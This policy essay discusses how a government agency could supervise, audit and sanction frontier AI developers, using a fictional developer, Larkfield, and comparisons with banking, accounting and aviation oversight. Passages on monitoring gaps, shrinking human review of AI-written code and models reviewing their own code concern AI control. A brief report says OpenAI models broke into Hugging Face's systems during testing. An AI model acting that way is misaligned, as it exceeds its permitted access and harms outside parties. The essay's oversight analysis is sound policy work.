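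Under the blueprint, the minimum can never fall, which could preserve a regulator's mistakes. Suppose the first standards require a classifier on every biology question, and five years later researchers find that it mostly blocks students and vaccine developers, while determined attackers get around it. If removing the classifier counted as lowering the minimum, every AI developer would have to keep it.

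ARI would allow technical requirements to relax as the science improves, as long as the public keeps at least the same margin of safety. The regulator could then replace the classifier with something equally good. This works well in a poultry plant, where someone can measure the margin, but no one can measure it at Larkfield. A regulator that wanted to drop the classifier there would have to defend a contested judgment, and leaving the old requirement alone would be easier. Developers might also hesitate to try an expensive safeguard if a successful trial could make it permanently compulsory.

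Minimum requirements that can never be loosened are safest for duties that are unlikely to prove mistaken, such as naming a responsible officer or listing changes to the framework. Requirements for particular technical measures should probably expire after a few years unless the regulator justifies them again. Under the blueprint, the whole law would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

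### What bank supervisors do all year

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2015), by Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes their work. The teams spend most of their time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that large banks send them on their businesses, risks and controls. They also meet regularly with the bank's people, from directors to specialists, and ask open questions such as how they "got comfortable" with a decision, which would rarely get a useful answer on a standard form.

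Supervisors also carry out targeted reviews, in which they study one subject in depth. The Federal Reserve plans these reviews for each bank every year and afterwards evaluates its own supervision.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors concentrated on individual banks and paid too little attention to risks that spread between them. Since then, they have used more horizontal reviews, which examine the same subject at several banks at once. In a stress test, for example, each bank estimates its losses in the same hypothetical recession.

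Such comparisons would be especially useful for AI, because nobody knows the right level for many safety measures. Suppose the agency asks five developers how long they spend trying to draw out a new model's full abilities. Four answer about 500 hours and Larkfield answers 40. The agency still doesn't know how many hours are enough, but it has a reason to visit Larkfield first.

ARI would give each AI developer a team of examiners modelled on the Federal Reserve's, alongside government staff who test the models. The testers might find that a model had crossed a threshold and the developer had done nothing about it, while the examiners might find that the developer had never run its own test.

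Examiners should have access to whatever a developer's own safety staff rely on. This could include records of a model's reasoning, logs with customers' names removed, and a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Examiners would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

Examiners could do much of their work remotely, as bank supervisors do, and visit the developer's offices when they needed direct access to a model's weights. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, keeps inspectors at power plants, where they can look at the equipment. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), instead calls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a law requiring embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. A company can end a voluntary arrangement like this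 but could not dismiss a government examiner.

Even constant supervision can miss problems. Supervisors cannot read everything, so they depend partly on what the company selects for them, and managers who want to hide something can discuss it in person instead of in writing. Problems that supervisors do find may also go unfixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

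### Why a check before release comes too late

Some proposals place the main government check just before a model's public release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan for a compulsory CAISI evaluation at that point. Under the plan, CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would have little effect unless CAISI had enough staff to keep up with every new model.

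More staff and the power to block releases would solve that problem, but a check at release would still come late. By then, employees may have used the model for months to write code, run experiments and train its successor. During that time, someone could steal the model, or a hidden flaw in it could affect the next one. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while still in internal testing. ARI's blueprint therefore counts internal use as deployment and applies the same standards to it.

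New York's RAISE Act requires quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use, and the FRONTIER Act would too, but these summaries can arrive months after a risk begins. If Larkfield began using a dangerous model internally on January 2, New York might not learn of it until April 30, when the first-quarter summary is due.

ARI would add separate reports on how much of its own research a company has automated with AI, because automated research could speed up every other risk and leave the standards out of date. People also tend to check less of the work as automation grows. Developers would report each quarter, and within four business days of any material change. This schedule is modeled on US securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly reports and announce major events promptly.

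Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for developers to publish regular reports on their overall risk, as well as a report on each model. Amodei, the company's chief executive, also wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. A government could hardly enforce such a limit without knowing how much research AI systems were already doing, so it would first need reports like ARI's.

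Developers could reasonably object to oversight of their research. Most experiments are harmless, many are secret, and an agency that received a report on each would learn little. Requiring a report when a test result crosses a threshold makes more sense. The law would also need a good definition of internal use, which the July text of the FRONTIER Act lacks. Without one, a developer could argue that the models in the Hugging Face incident were only being tested, not used. The definition should cover any run, including a test, in which a model can act on the internet or on the company's working systems.

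### A year at Larkfield

The year and the law described below are fictional. The law takes its government examiners from ARI's blueprint and several of its deadlines from the FRONTIER Act. It leaves out the private verifiers that both proposals would allow.

In January, Larkfield registers by paying a fee and supplying its business names and addresses, three contacts, and a list of everyone who owns at least 5% of it, so the agency can see who controls the company. Without a current registration, Larkfield may not develop, release or run a frontier model. The agency may reject an incomplete form, but it may not refuse registration because it dislikes Larkfield's framework. The agency assigns a permanent team of five people to the company, including a biologist and a security engineer.

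Larkfield files its unredacted framework in February with a list of nine material changes. Last year it promised to test each model with the tools its users would have, but now it promises only "appropriate" tools. The minimum standards require testing with the users' tools, so the agency sends that part back and gives Larkfield 30 days to correct it. Larkfield has also cut its biology trial from sixty graduates to thirty. The standards set no minimum number of participants, so the agency cannot reject this change automatically.

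In March the team asks how Larkfield decided that the smaller trial was adequate. The head of safety explains that biology graduates are hard to recruit. In last year's trial, the pass rates were 40% with the model and 10% without it. The team's statistician calculates that a trial with sixty people would detect a real difference of that size about four times in five, while a trial with thirty would detect it only about half the time. The agency could accept the change, advise against it, or begin a formal review of whether the framework is still adequate. It advises against the change, and Larkfield goes back to sixty people.

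The first quarterly report on automated research arrives at the end of April. AI agents used 35% of Larkfield's research computing without a person directing each step, up from 18% in the previous quarter. They made 6,000 changes to the company's code each day, up from 1,500. Staff checked 300 a day in both quarters, so the share they checked fell from 20% to 5%.

ARI's blueprint includes a test of whether human oversight is meaningful, based on whether people can step in before others build on the AI's work, have enough time and information to judge it, and remain in control under the procedures. Larkfield's staff clearly no longer have time to assess every change. Even if the 300 changes they check each day are a random sample and all are sound, nearly 1% of all changes, or up to about 60 a day, could be faulty. The agency cannot penalise Larkfield for a truthful report, but it can inspect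 the records or ask for more frequent reports, and it chooses to ask for monthly figures.

Larkfield's researchers start using a new model on June 1, and the company plans to release it in October. On Tuesday, June 8, tests show that the model can complete most week-long projects without help, which crosses the framework's threshold for automated research. Larkfield must report this to the agency within four business days, by the following Monday. The report gives the test results and the safeguards that the framework now requires, including software that monitors everything the model does to training code. The agency could let the work continue, ask for tighter limits, or seek an emergency order. It asks Larkfield to restrict the model to forty researchers and schedules an examination. If the agency had reviewed models only at release, its review would have started four months later.

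Six examiners spend three weeks at the company in July. They begin with its procedures and look more closely where something seems wrong. They find from the logs that the monitoring software was off on one group of machines for nine days in June, although a manager had told the agency that the software covered every group. This gap in monitoring breaks Larkfield's framework. The examiners also find a weakness in the framework, which lets the new model review code that it has written. The agency asks four other developers how they review code written by their models, and learns that three of them use a person or a different model. Their answers show that the alternative is practical, though they don't prove that Larkfield's method is unsafe.

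In August the agency sends its written findings, with evidence and a deadline for each one. Like the Federal Reserve, it separates matters that need attention from those that need immediate attention. Larkfield has three days to close the gap in its monitoring and 60 days to change how it reviews code. Larkfield must describe what it will do within 14 days, and the agency then has seven days to say whether the plan is good enough. The FRONTIER Act sets the same 14-day and seven-day periods for a developer and its private verifier.

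Larkfield accepts the first finding but disputes the second, because nobody has shown that the model overlooks its own mistakes. Under ARI's blueprint, work would normally stop until the two sides had settled such a dispute. That protects the public, but it gives examiners a lot of power in what may be an honest technical disagreement. Here the agency lets Larkfield continue under the June limits while Larkfield runs an experiment. Larkfield hides 200 faults in code that the model wrote. The model finds 124 and a different model finds 171, so Larkfield changes its procedure.

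The examiners return in October, confirm both corrections and close the findings. Larkfield releases the model later that month. If the company had missed the deadlines, the agency would have had to decide whether to use its stronger powers.

In December the agency begins its next review of the minimum standards. It invites comments on a proposed rule that no developer may rely on a model as the only reviewer of training code that the same model wrote. Osmer objects that future models may be better than any other reviewer at finding their own mistakes. The agency adds an exception for any developer that can demonstrate this in an experiment with hidden faults.

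## Who should audit the developers?

The agency's own examiners should judge whether a framework is adequate, at least until private firms have shown they can do so reliably. Private auditors could do much of the routine compliance checking if the agency chose them, controlled their pay and rechecked some of their work. In a field experiment in India, auditors working under those conditions filed far fewer false reports. Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act instead let each developer choose its own auditor.

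### Four possible auditors

Four groups could check Larkfield's biology trial. Internal auditors would be Larkfield employees who took no part in the trial. An outside auditor would be a firm that Larkfield hired. An independent verification organisation (IVO) would also be a private firm, but would need a government licence. Examiners would work for the agency.

| | Access | Expertise | Cost | Conflict of interest |
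|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal auditors** | Usually the widest, and available every day | Know the company's systems but may share its blind spots | Salaries, with little extra security | The company controls their pay and careers |
| **Outside auditor the developer chooses** | Depends on the contract, or on the law if the audit is compulsory | Accounting firms know auditing, and evaluation firms know models | A fee, plus staff time and security | The developer can hire someone else next year |
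| **Licensed IVO** | Unredacted records, staff and systems under the FRONTIER Act | The government reviews its methods and staff first | Frequent assessments, plus the cost of licensing | The developer may still choose it, but the government can revoke its licence |
| **Agency examiners** | Whatever the law allows | Can compare developers, but the agency must compete for specialists | Taxes or industry fees | No client to lose, but possible political pressure or hopes of an industry job |

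Internal auditors are worth having because they can catch mistakes early and cheaply. But Bank of America's internal auditors missed long-standing problems that government examiners later found. The harder choice is whether private firms or the agency should do the external audits.

### The case for private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made the general argument for private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wants and license the regulators, which would compete to find good ways of achieving those results. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators.

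A private verifier could offer a biologist roughly what Larkfield would pay, which government pay scales rarely allow. It could also hire faster and change a test as soon as a new model made it useless. One team of virologists could serve several developers, none of which would have enough work to employ the team all year.

The agency could get many of these benefits by hiring the same virologists as contractors, who would earn private-sector pay without depending on Larkfield for their next job. Private verifiers are therefore most attractive if the agency can't hire or contract quickly enough. ARI expects that the government can maintain deep expertise but probably won't have enough staff to examine every developer continuously as the industry grows.

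Verifiers may compete to find dangers more quickly, but when the company under review is the customer, they may also compete to be easy to satisfy. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by overseeing the private regulators and withdrawing licences from those that fail.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, only a licensed IVO could carry out the largest developers' adequacy assessments. Suppose Hobday, a fictional testing firm, wants a licence. It first sends the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan that describes:

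- the benchmarks, technology and methods it would use to judge a developer;
- how it would recommend corrections and check that the developer had made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date;
- any subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone doing the work.

The Under Secretary must then find that Hobday has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry, and that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk mitigation in the models it assesses. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on the decision.

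The second finding is very hard to make if it is read strictly, because nobody has a method that ensures this for frontier models. A cautious Under Secretary might therefore not license any IVO. Developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that has room for a client, so the adequacy assessments would never start if no IVO were licensed. The annual compliance audits would still go ahead, because those auditors don't need a licence.

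Once licensed and hired, Hobday could demand Larkfield's unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. Larkfield could impose reasonable security rules, but Hobday would have to report any that seriously limited its work. Hobday would send each assessment to Larkfield and the Under Secretary at the same time, which would make it harder for Larkfield to soften a bad report before officials saw it. A compliance auditor's report would instead reach officials through the developer, with redactions.

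If Hobday concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to file a new report. If it determined that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary would then consider an emergency order.

The 72 hours begin when Hobday reaches its conclusion, not when it first sees evidence of danger. A verifier worried about losing its largest client could therefore put off its conclusion by asking for more tests. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by requiring verifiers to report specified warning signs even when they are unsure what the signs mean.

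The bill's regulations would have to require the Under Secretary to revoke Hobday's licence if:

- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- a change compromised its independence;
- models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards;
- new technology made its methods obsolete;
- it failed to meet its other duties under the act.

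Hobday could keep its licence after verifying an inadequately protected model if it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction that Larkfield failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to put warnings in writing. It may also encourage them to warn about everything, much as banks file too many reports of suspicious customers.

The bill's main weakness is that the developer still picks the verifier. Hobday, the verifier, might own no shares in Larkfield, the developer, but earn 60% of its revenue from it, which would make Hobday reluctant to report problems. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules and could perhaps limit such dependence. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many verifiers existed and whether they were independent.

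### Government examiners first

ARI's blueprint is based on the view that no healthy market for verifiers exists yet. It divides the work by risk domain, such as biological weapons or hacking, and moves each domain through up to three phases.

| Phase | First examiner | Second examiner |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | Government | None |
| **Two** | Government | A private verifier that the developer chooses |
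| **Three** | A private verifier that the developer chooses | A private verifier that the government assigns |

A domain would move to the next phase only after a designated official certified, against fixed criteria, that enough accredited verifiers existed. Hacking could therefore reach phase two while biology stayed in phase one. Even in phase three, the government would still conduct some of the examinations in every domain, so that its staff kept their skills and could check the private firms' work.

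Having two examiners also makes leniency easier to spot. If Hobday passed Larkfield's security but the government's team found serious faults, officials would review the difference, and Hobday could lose its accreditation if it had acted in bad faith.

ARI would let private firms take over only compliance checks. It would keep adequacy assessments with the government permanently because they help determine what future standards require. The FRONTIER Act would give those assessments to private verifiers. ARI has the better argument. Someone has to decide how much danger the public should accept, and officials who answer to an elected government have a stronger claim to make that choice than a firm the developer hired.

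ARI's approach depends on the government having capable examiners from the first day. If it can't recruit them, the examinations in phase one will be weak, and no private firm will make up for them. The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem with its verifiers, though, since officials who know too little to examine Larkfield would also struggle to judge Hobday's plan.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

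The strongest evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting factories to get an annual environmental audit. Factories hired and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year and measured air and water pollution.

The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing inaccurate reports. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

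Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
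- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Toward the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories still under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

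Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings under the old rules and about 5% under the new ones. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories with the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), almost entirely because the dirtiest factories cut back. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits. The size of the fall is less certain than the effect on honesty, because a few factories under the old rules had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped such values, the estimate shrank to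 between 0.11 and 0.14.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it separately. They expected the changes to depend on one another. For example, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and rechecks would do less good if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find clients.

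### Would the same rules work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. But the conflict of interest they studied also arises outside Indian factories. They cite research comparing two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between the agencies' ratings was wider when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

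Central payment would transfer to AI most easily. Larkfield could pay its audit fee into an agency-run fund, as ARI proposes, and the agency could set the fee high enough for a thorough review. Larkfield would also have to give up choosing its auditor, because a firm that wants to be rehired next year has reason to please Larkfield even if the agency pays it. In phase three, ARI would give the government control of one auditor assignment but leave the other with the developer.

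Random assignment would be less effective in a small market. Gujarat had 34 audit firms in the second year of the experiment. If frontier AI had five developers and three verifiers, each verifier would have fewer than two clients on average, so almost any client would account for a large part of its income. A rule capping each client at 25% of a verifier's revenue would require every verifier to have at least four clients or substantial other work.

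ARI's division by risk domain would help. A firm that checked only biological risks could work for all five developers and earn 20% of its revenue from each. But one firm's mistake would then affect the whole industry, and the agency would have nobody else to assign. The agency might also hesitate to revoke the firm's licence, even if the firm did poor work. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after auditing Enron, the world's five largest accounting firms became four, which made losing another harder to accept.

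Rechecks would work well for some questions. A second team can find out whether Larkfield really recruited sixty graduates, just as an engineering college could remeasure a factory's smoke. But no similar measurement can show whether the trial was a good test of the model. If the agency paid bonuses for accuracy on that question, it would mostly be rewarding auditors for agreeing with whoever did the recheck.

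The Gujarat experiment is thus a good guide for compliance audits but a weaker one for adequacy assessments. It also shows that auditor licensing and rotation, both in place before the experiment, can fail when the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

### Who audits the auditors?

US accounting has a permanent version of Gujarat's rechecks. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its staff choose some of a firm's audits, mostly those they consider risky, and read the auditor's files to see whether the evidence supported the audit opinion.

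The most-watched result is the share of audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence. For all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB put this at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, two decades after its inspections began. The results for the six largest firms, which Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, reported in August, have improved sharply:

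| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deloitte** | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| **EY** | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| **KPMG** | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| **PwC** | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **BDO** | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| **Grant Thornton** | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors look for difficult audits, so these rates don't describe the average one. The PCAOB's *Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. The auditor may have reached the right answer without doing enough work to support it.

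The board's staff reported in October that a broad range of firms had continued to improve (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the board for 12 years, is sceptical. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculated that earlier trends would have put the four largest firms' combined deficiency rate for 2025 at 14% to 17%, compared with the actual rate of 8%.

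In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but the Senate removed that provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, then replaced all but one of the board's members. The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026).

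An accounting firm sees a draft of its inspection report and has 30 days to challenge the findings. Kramer suspects that the board may have removed some findings after such challenges, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the process is confidential. A change in which audits the inspectors selected could also have lowered the rate. The public can't tell whether the audits improved or the inspections became less strict.

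An AI agency could avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing part of its sample at random every year and publishing those results separately, so that outsiders could compare one year with the next. The board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, instead wants to shift away from reviewing individual audits and toward examining each firm's system of quality control, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. Logothetis argues that a small sample of audits gives an incomplete picture of how a firm works. That is true, but a firm can have an impressive system and still produce poor audits, so inspectors need to look at both.

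ARI uses the board as its model for supervising private verifiers. Inspectors would open Hobday's file on Larkfield, ask for the raw trial results, and check whether those results supported Hobday's conclusion. With only a few verifiers to watch, the agency could also repeat some of the tests. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order another assessment to confirm a verifier's findings. Unlike the law on accounting firms, the Act would not require a public inspection report on each verifier, so a weak verifier would be harder to recognise.

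### What went wrong at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows what can happen when an agency delegates too much. A manufacturer must prove to the FAA that a new aircraft meets safety rules. The FAA has long let some of the manufacturer's own employees check the proof on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to do all the checking itself.

In 2009 Boeing began operating under a system that let it choose and manage these employees. Previously, the FAA had appointed them and they had reported directly to it. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39% of those who answered saw signs of undue pressure.

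The 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful late in development, but key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. In 2015 one of Boeing's delegated employees had asked whether the design was vulnerable to a faulty sensor, but Boeing kept the design. Faulty sensor readings later triggered the software on both flights that crashed.

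The FAA handed more of the approval work to Boeing as the project went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing was responsible for 28 of 87 certification plans at first and 79 of 91 by late 2016. The FAA was therefore less directly involved when it needed to understand a changed design.

Delegation alone does not explain the crashes. Flying became much safer during decades when the FAA relied heavily on manufacturers' employees, and Boeing misled officials about the software. But the delegated employees worked for Boeing managers who wanted the aircraft finished, and the FAA knew too little to notice what it was missing. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve such employees individually and to give them FAA advisers they could contact directly.

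A licensed AI verifier would be more independent than Boeing's delegated employees, since it would not work for the developer. The agency could still lose its own understanding if it only read other people's reports. ARI's rule that the government must always carry out some examinations addresses this. The agency should also do its own review when a developer makes a large late change, such as giving a finished model control of other software, even if a private firm has approved the earlier version.

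### Should passing an audit limit liability?

Some proposals reward developers that pass an audit with protection from lawsuits. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed voluntary certification by private bodies that the government authorised. Certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misused their models. This could persuade developers to accept outside checks without a mandate, and it would spare them from having juries decide, after a disaster, what they should have done.

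The protection could also discourage a developer from doing more than the auditor required. In the earlier example, halving the chance of a catastrophe reduced Larkfield's expected liability by $200 million. Suppose that after passing its audit Larkfield discovers a safeguard that would do this for $50 million. Buying it would make financial sense if Larkfield were still liable, but if passing the audit has removed the liability, the safeguard saves Larkfield nothing.

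Full protection from liability is also hard to justify when audits can be wrong and are already compulsory. ARI would give developers neither immunity nor a presumption in their favour for passing an examination. A sensible middle course is to let courts treat a passed audit as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that the developer was careful. US courts generally treat compliance with safety regulations this way in negligence cases. A developer that hid a problem from its auditor, or learned of a new danger after the audit, would still be accountable for it.

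The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers instead. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists no matching protection for developers. If Hobday held a licence when it assessed Larkfield's model, people could sue it over a resulting catastrophe only if its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. They could not sue over carelessness or property loss alone.

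Without some protection from liability, Hobday might never enter the market. A small firm could lose everything over one honest mistake about a technology nobody fully understands, and it might be unable to buy insurance. Liability also could not compensate many victims, since if Hobday had $40 million, it could pay only 0.04% of a $100 billion loss.

But $40 million would still be a lot for Hobday to lose, and that risk would encourage careful work. ARI would therefore allow limited protection while government examiners were checking the same things, then reduce it as the public came to rely on the private firms. A cap on damages for carelessness, set at several times the audit fee, could serve the same purpose. Hobday could insure against a known maximum, and it would still have money at stake each time it signed a report.

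## What could the agency do about a breach or an inadequate framework?

An agency could respond to poor safety practices in steps, starting with a private warning and ending with an order to shut a model down. The three US state laws rely almost entirely on fines, and they punish a developer for breaking its own framework but not for following an inadequate one. The FRONTIER Act would allow larger fines and add an emergency power to stop a model, with little in between. Even without such a law, the federal government issued an export-control order in June 2026 that led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for nineteen days.

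### From a warning to a shutdown

In the fictional year described earlier, Larkfield fixed both problems that examiners found: a nine-day gap in monitoring, which broke its framework, and a weakness in the framework itself, which let a model review its own code. If it had ignored its deadlines, an agency with a full set of powers could have taken these steps:

1. It writes privately to Larkfield's board, which costs little and keeps the conversation frank.
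2. It orders Larkfield to fix the problems by a new date.
3. It announces publicly that Larkfield has failed to do so, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
4. It fines the company, or asks a court to.
5. It restricts the model, for example by keeping it away from training code.
6. It orders Larkfield to stop running the model altogether.

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite drew a sequence like this as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base. They argued that regulators can settle most cases by persuasion because companies know that harsher measures are available. The gradual approach suits ordinary failings, but if Larkfield's model were breaking into other companies' systems, the agency would have to begin with the shutdown.

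The two problems also call for different treatment. Larkfield promised to monitor its model and didn't, so a fine is easy to justify. With the code review, Larkfield followed its framework, and no rule required it to do anything else. A fine would punish it for missing a standard that nobody had set, but doing nothing would leave the danger in place. It would be fairer for the agency to order a correction, let Larkfield contest the order, and fine the company only if it lost and still refused to comply.

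### How large are the fines?

| Law | Maximum fine | Could it fine Larkfield for the monitoring gap? | Could it fine Larkfield for the weak code review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | $1 million per violation | Yes | No |
| **New York RAISE Act** | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Yes | No |
| **Illinois SB 315** | The attorney general sues for a penalty | Yes | No |
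| **EU AI Act** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if the gap left a systemic risk unmitigated | Yes, on the same condition |
| **FRONTIER Act (July text)** | $1 million per violation per day | Yes, up to $9 million for nine days | Probably only if it fell below a federal minimum requirement |

The California figure comes from Brookings. In all three states the attorney general has to bring the case, and a lawsuit can take years. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the attacks on Hugging Face.

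How a law counts violations matters as much as the maximum fine for each one. Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion leaves its monitoring off for 90 days. The FRONTIER Act would treat each day as a separate violation, so the fine could reach 90 × $1 million, or $90 million. The EU could fine the developer up to 3% of its turnover, or $1.5 billion. A California court might count the whole episode as one violation, which would limit the fine to $1 million. The developer takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, $90 million in 16 hours and $1.5 billion in 11 days.

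Smaller companies would find the daily fine much harder to bear. If Larkfield had $80 million in annual revenue, a $90 million fine would exceed its revenue for the year. Three percent of that revenue would be $2.4 million, so the EU's limit of €15 million would apply instead. A legislature that wants to deter both large and small companies could set the fine as a percentage of revenue, with a daily minimum.

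These figures are maximums, but a developer that broke several duties at once could owe more. A fine deters a company only if it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rules. In the earlier example, a two-month delay cost Larkfield $900 million in profit, so its managers might decide that a $90 million fine is worth paying.

Heavy fines can also discourage a company from looking for its own mistakes. ARI would protect developers that find and correct errors in their reports in good faith, while penalising those that knowingly make false statements. An agency could similarly set much lower fines for developers that quickly report breaches of their frameworks.

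### Who can order a correction?

The EU has the clearest power to make a developer improve an inadequate safeguard before a disaster is imminent. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to require changes. Before it does, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. If the provider ignores a required measure, the Commission can fine it under Article 101.

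The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a licensed verifier that finds a very large developer's safeguards inadequate must recommend corrections. The developer must reply with its plans, and the Under Secretary receives the verifier's opinion of those plans.

The developer can be fined for refusing to hire a verifier, denying it access, failing to respond or misrepresenting its response, but not for rejecting the verifier's recommendations. Suppose Larkfield were large enough for this part of the bill to apply. If it replied, truthfully and on time, that it would keep letting the model review its own code, it would owe no fine. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, and Larkfield would have to publish a redacted version of the verifier's report, but neither step would change the code review.

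Two other provisions might help. The Under Secretary would have to write regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase appears in a list of rules for verifiers and probably concerns their conduct. The Under Secretary could also set a minimum requirement that forbade Larkfield's method. But the bill's fines cover violations of its framework section, which doesn't mention the minimum requirements. A court might have to decide whether falling below them was an offence, unless Congress added a sentence to the bill to settle this.

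Several House members were working on alternatives in November 2026. Representative Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The reported changes do not include a power to order corrections. Trahan had published a summary but no bill text by November 26. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced a second proposal on the day Trahan's summary appeared, also only in outline. The final wording of these proposals would determine the extent of any power to order corrections.

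The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, comes closer. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to review a powerful model before release, and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway, so the power would depend on the NSA having enough reviewers. Like other checks at release, the review would miss the risks of earlier internal use.

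### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. The order could cover development and internal use as well as public release. It could also forbid just a single use, or allow the model to run only with specified safeguards. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that official.

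If the Secretary believed that a criminal group was about to get a working cyber weapon from Larkfield's model, the process would run as follows.

The Secretary would first have to tell Larkfield about the concern and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If there was no time for that, the Secretary could act at once but would have to explain why in writing. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a full technical assessment.

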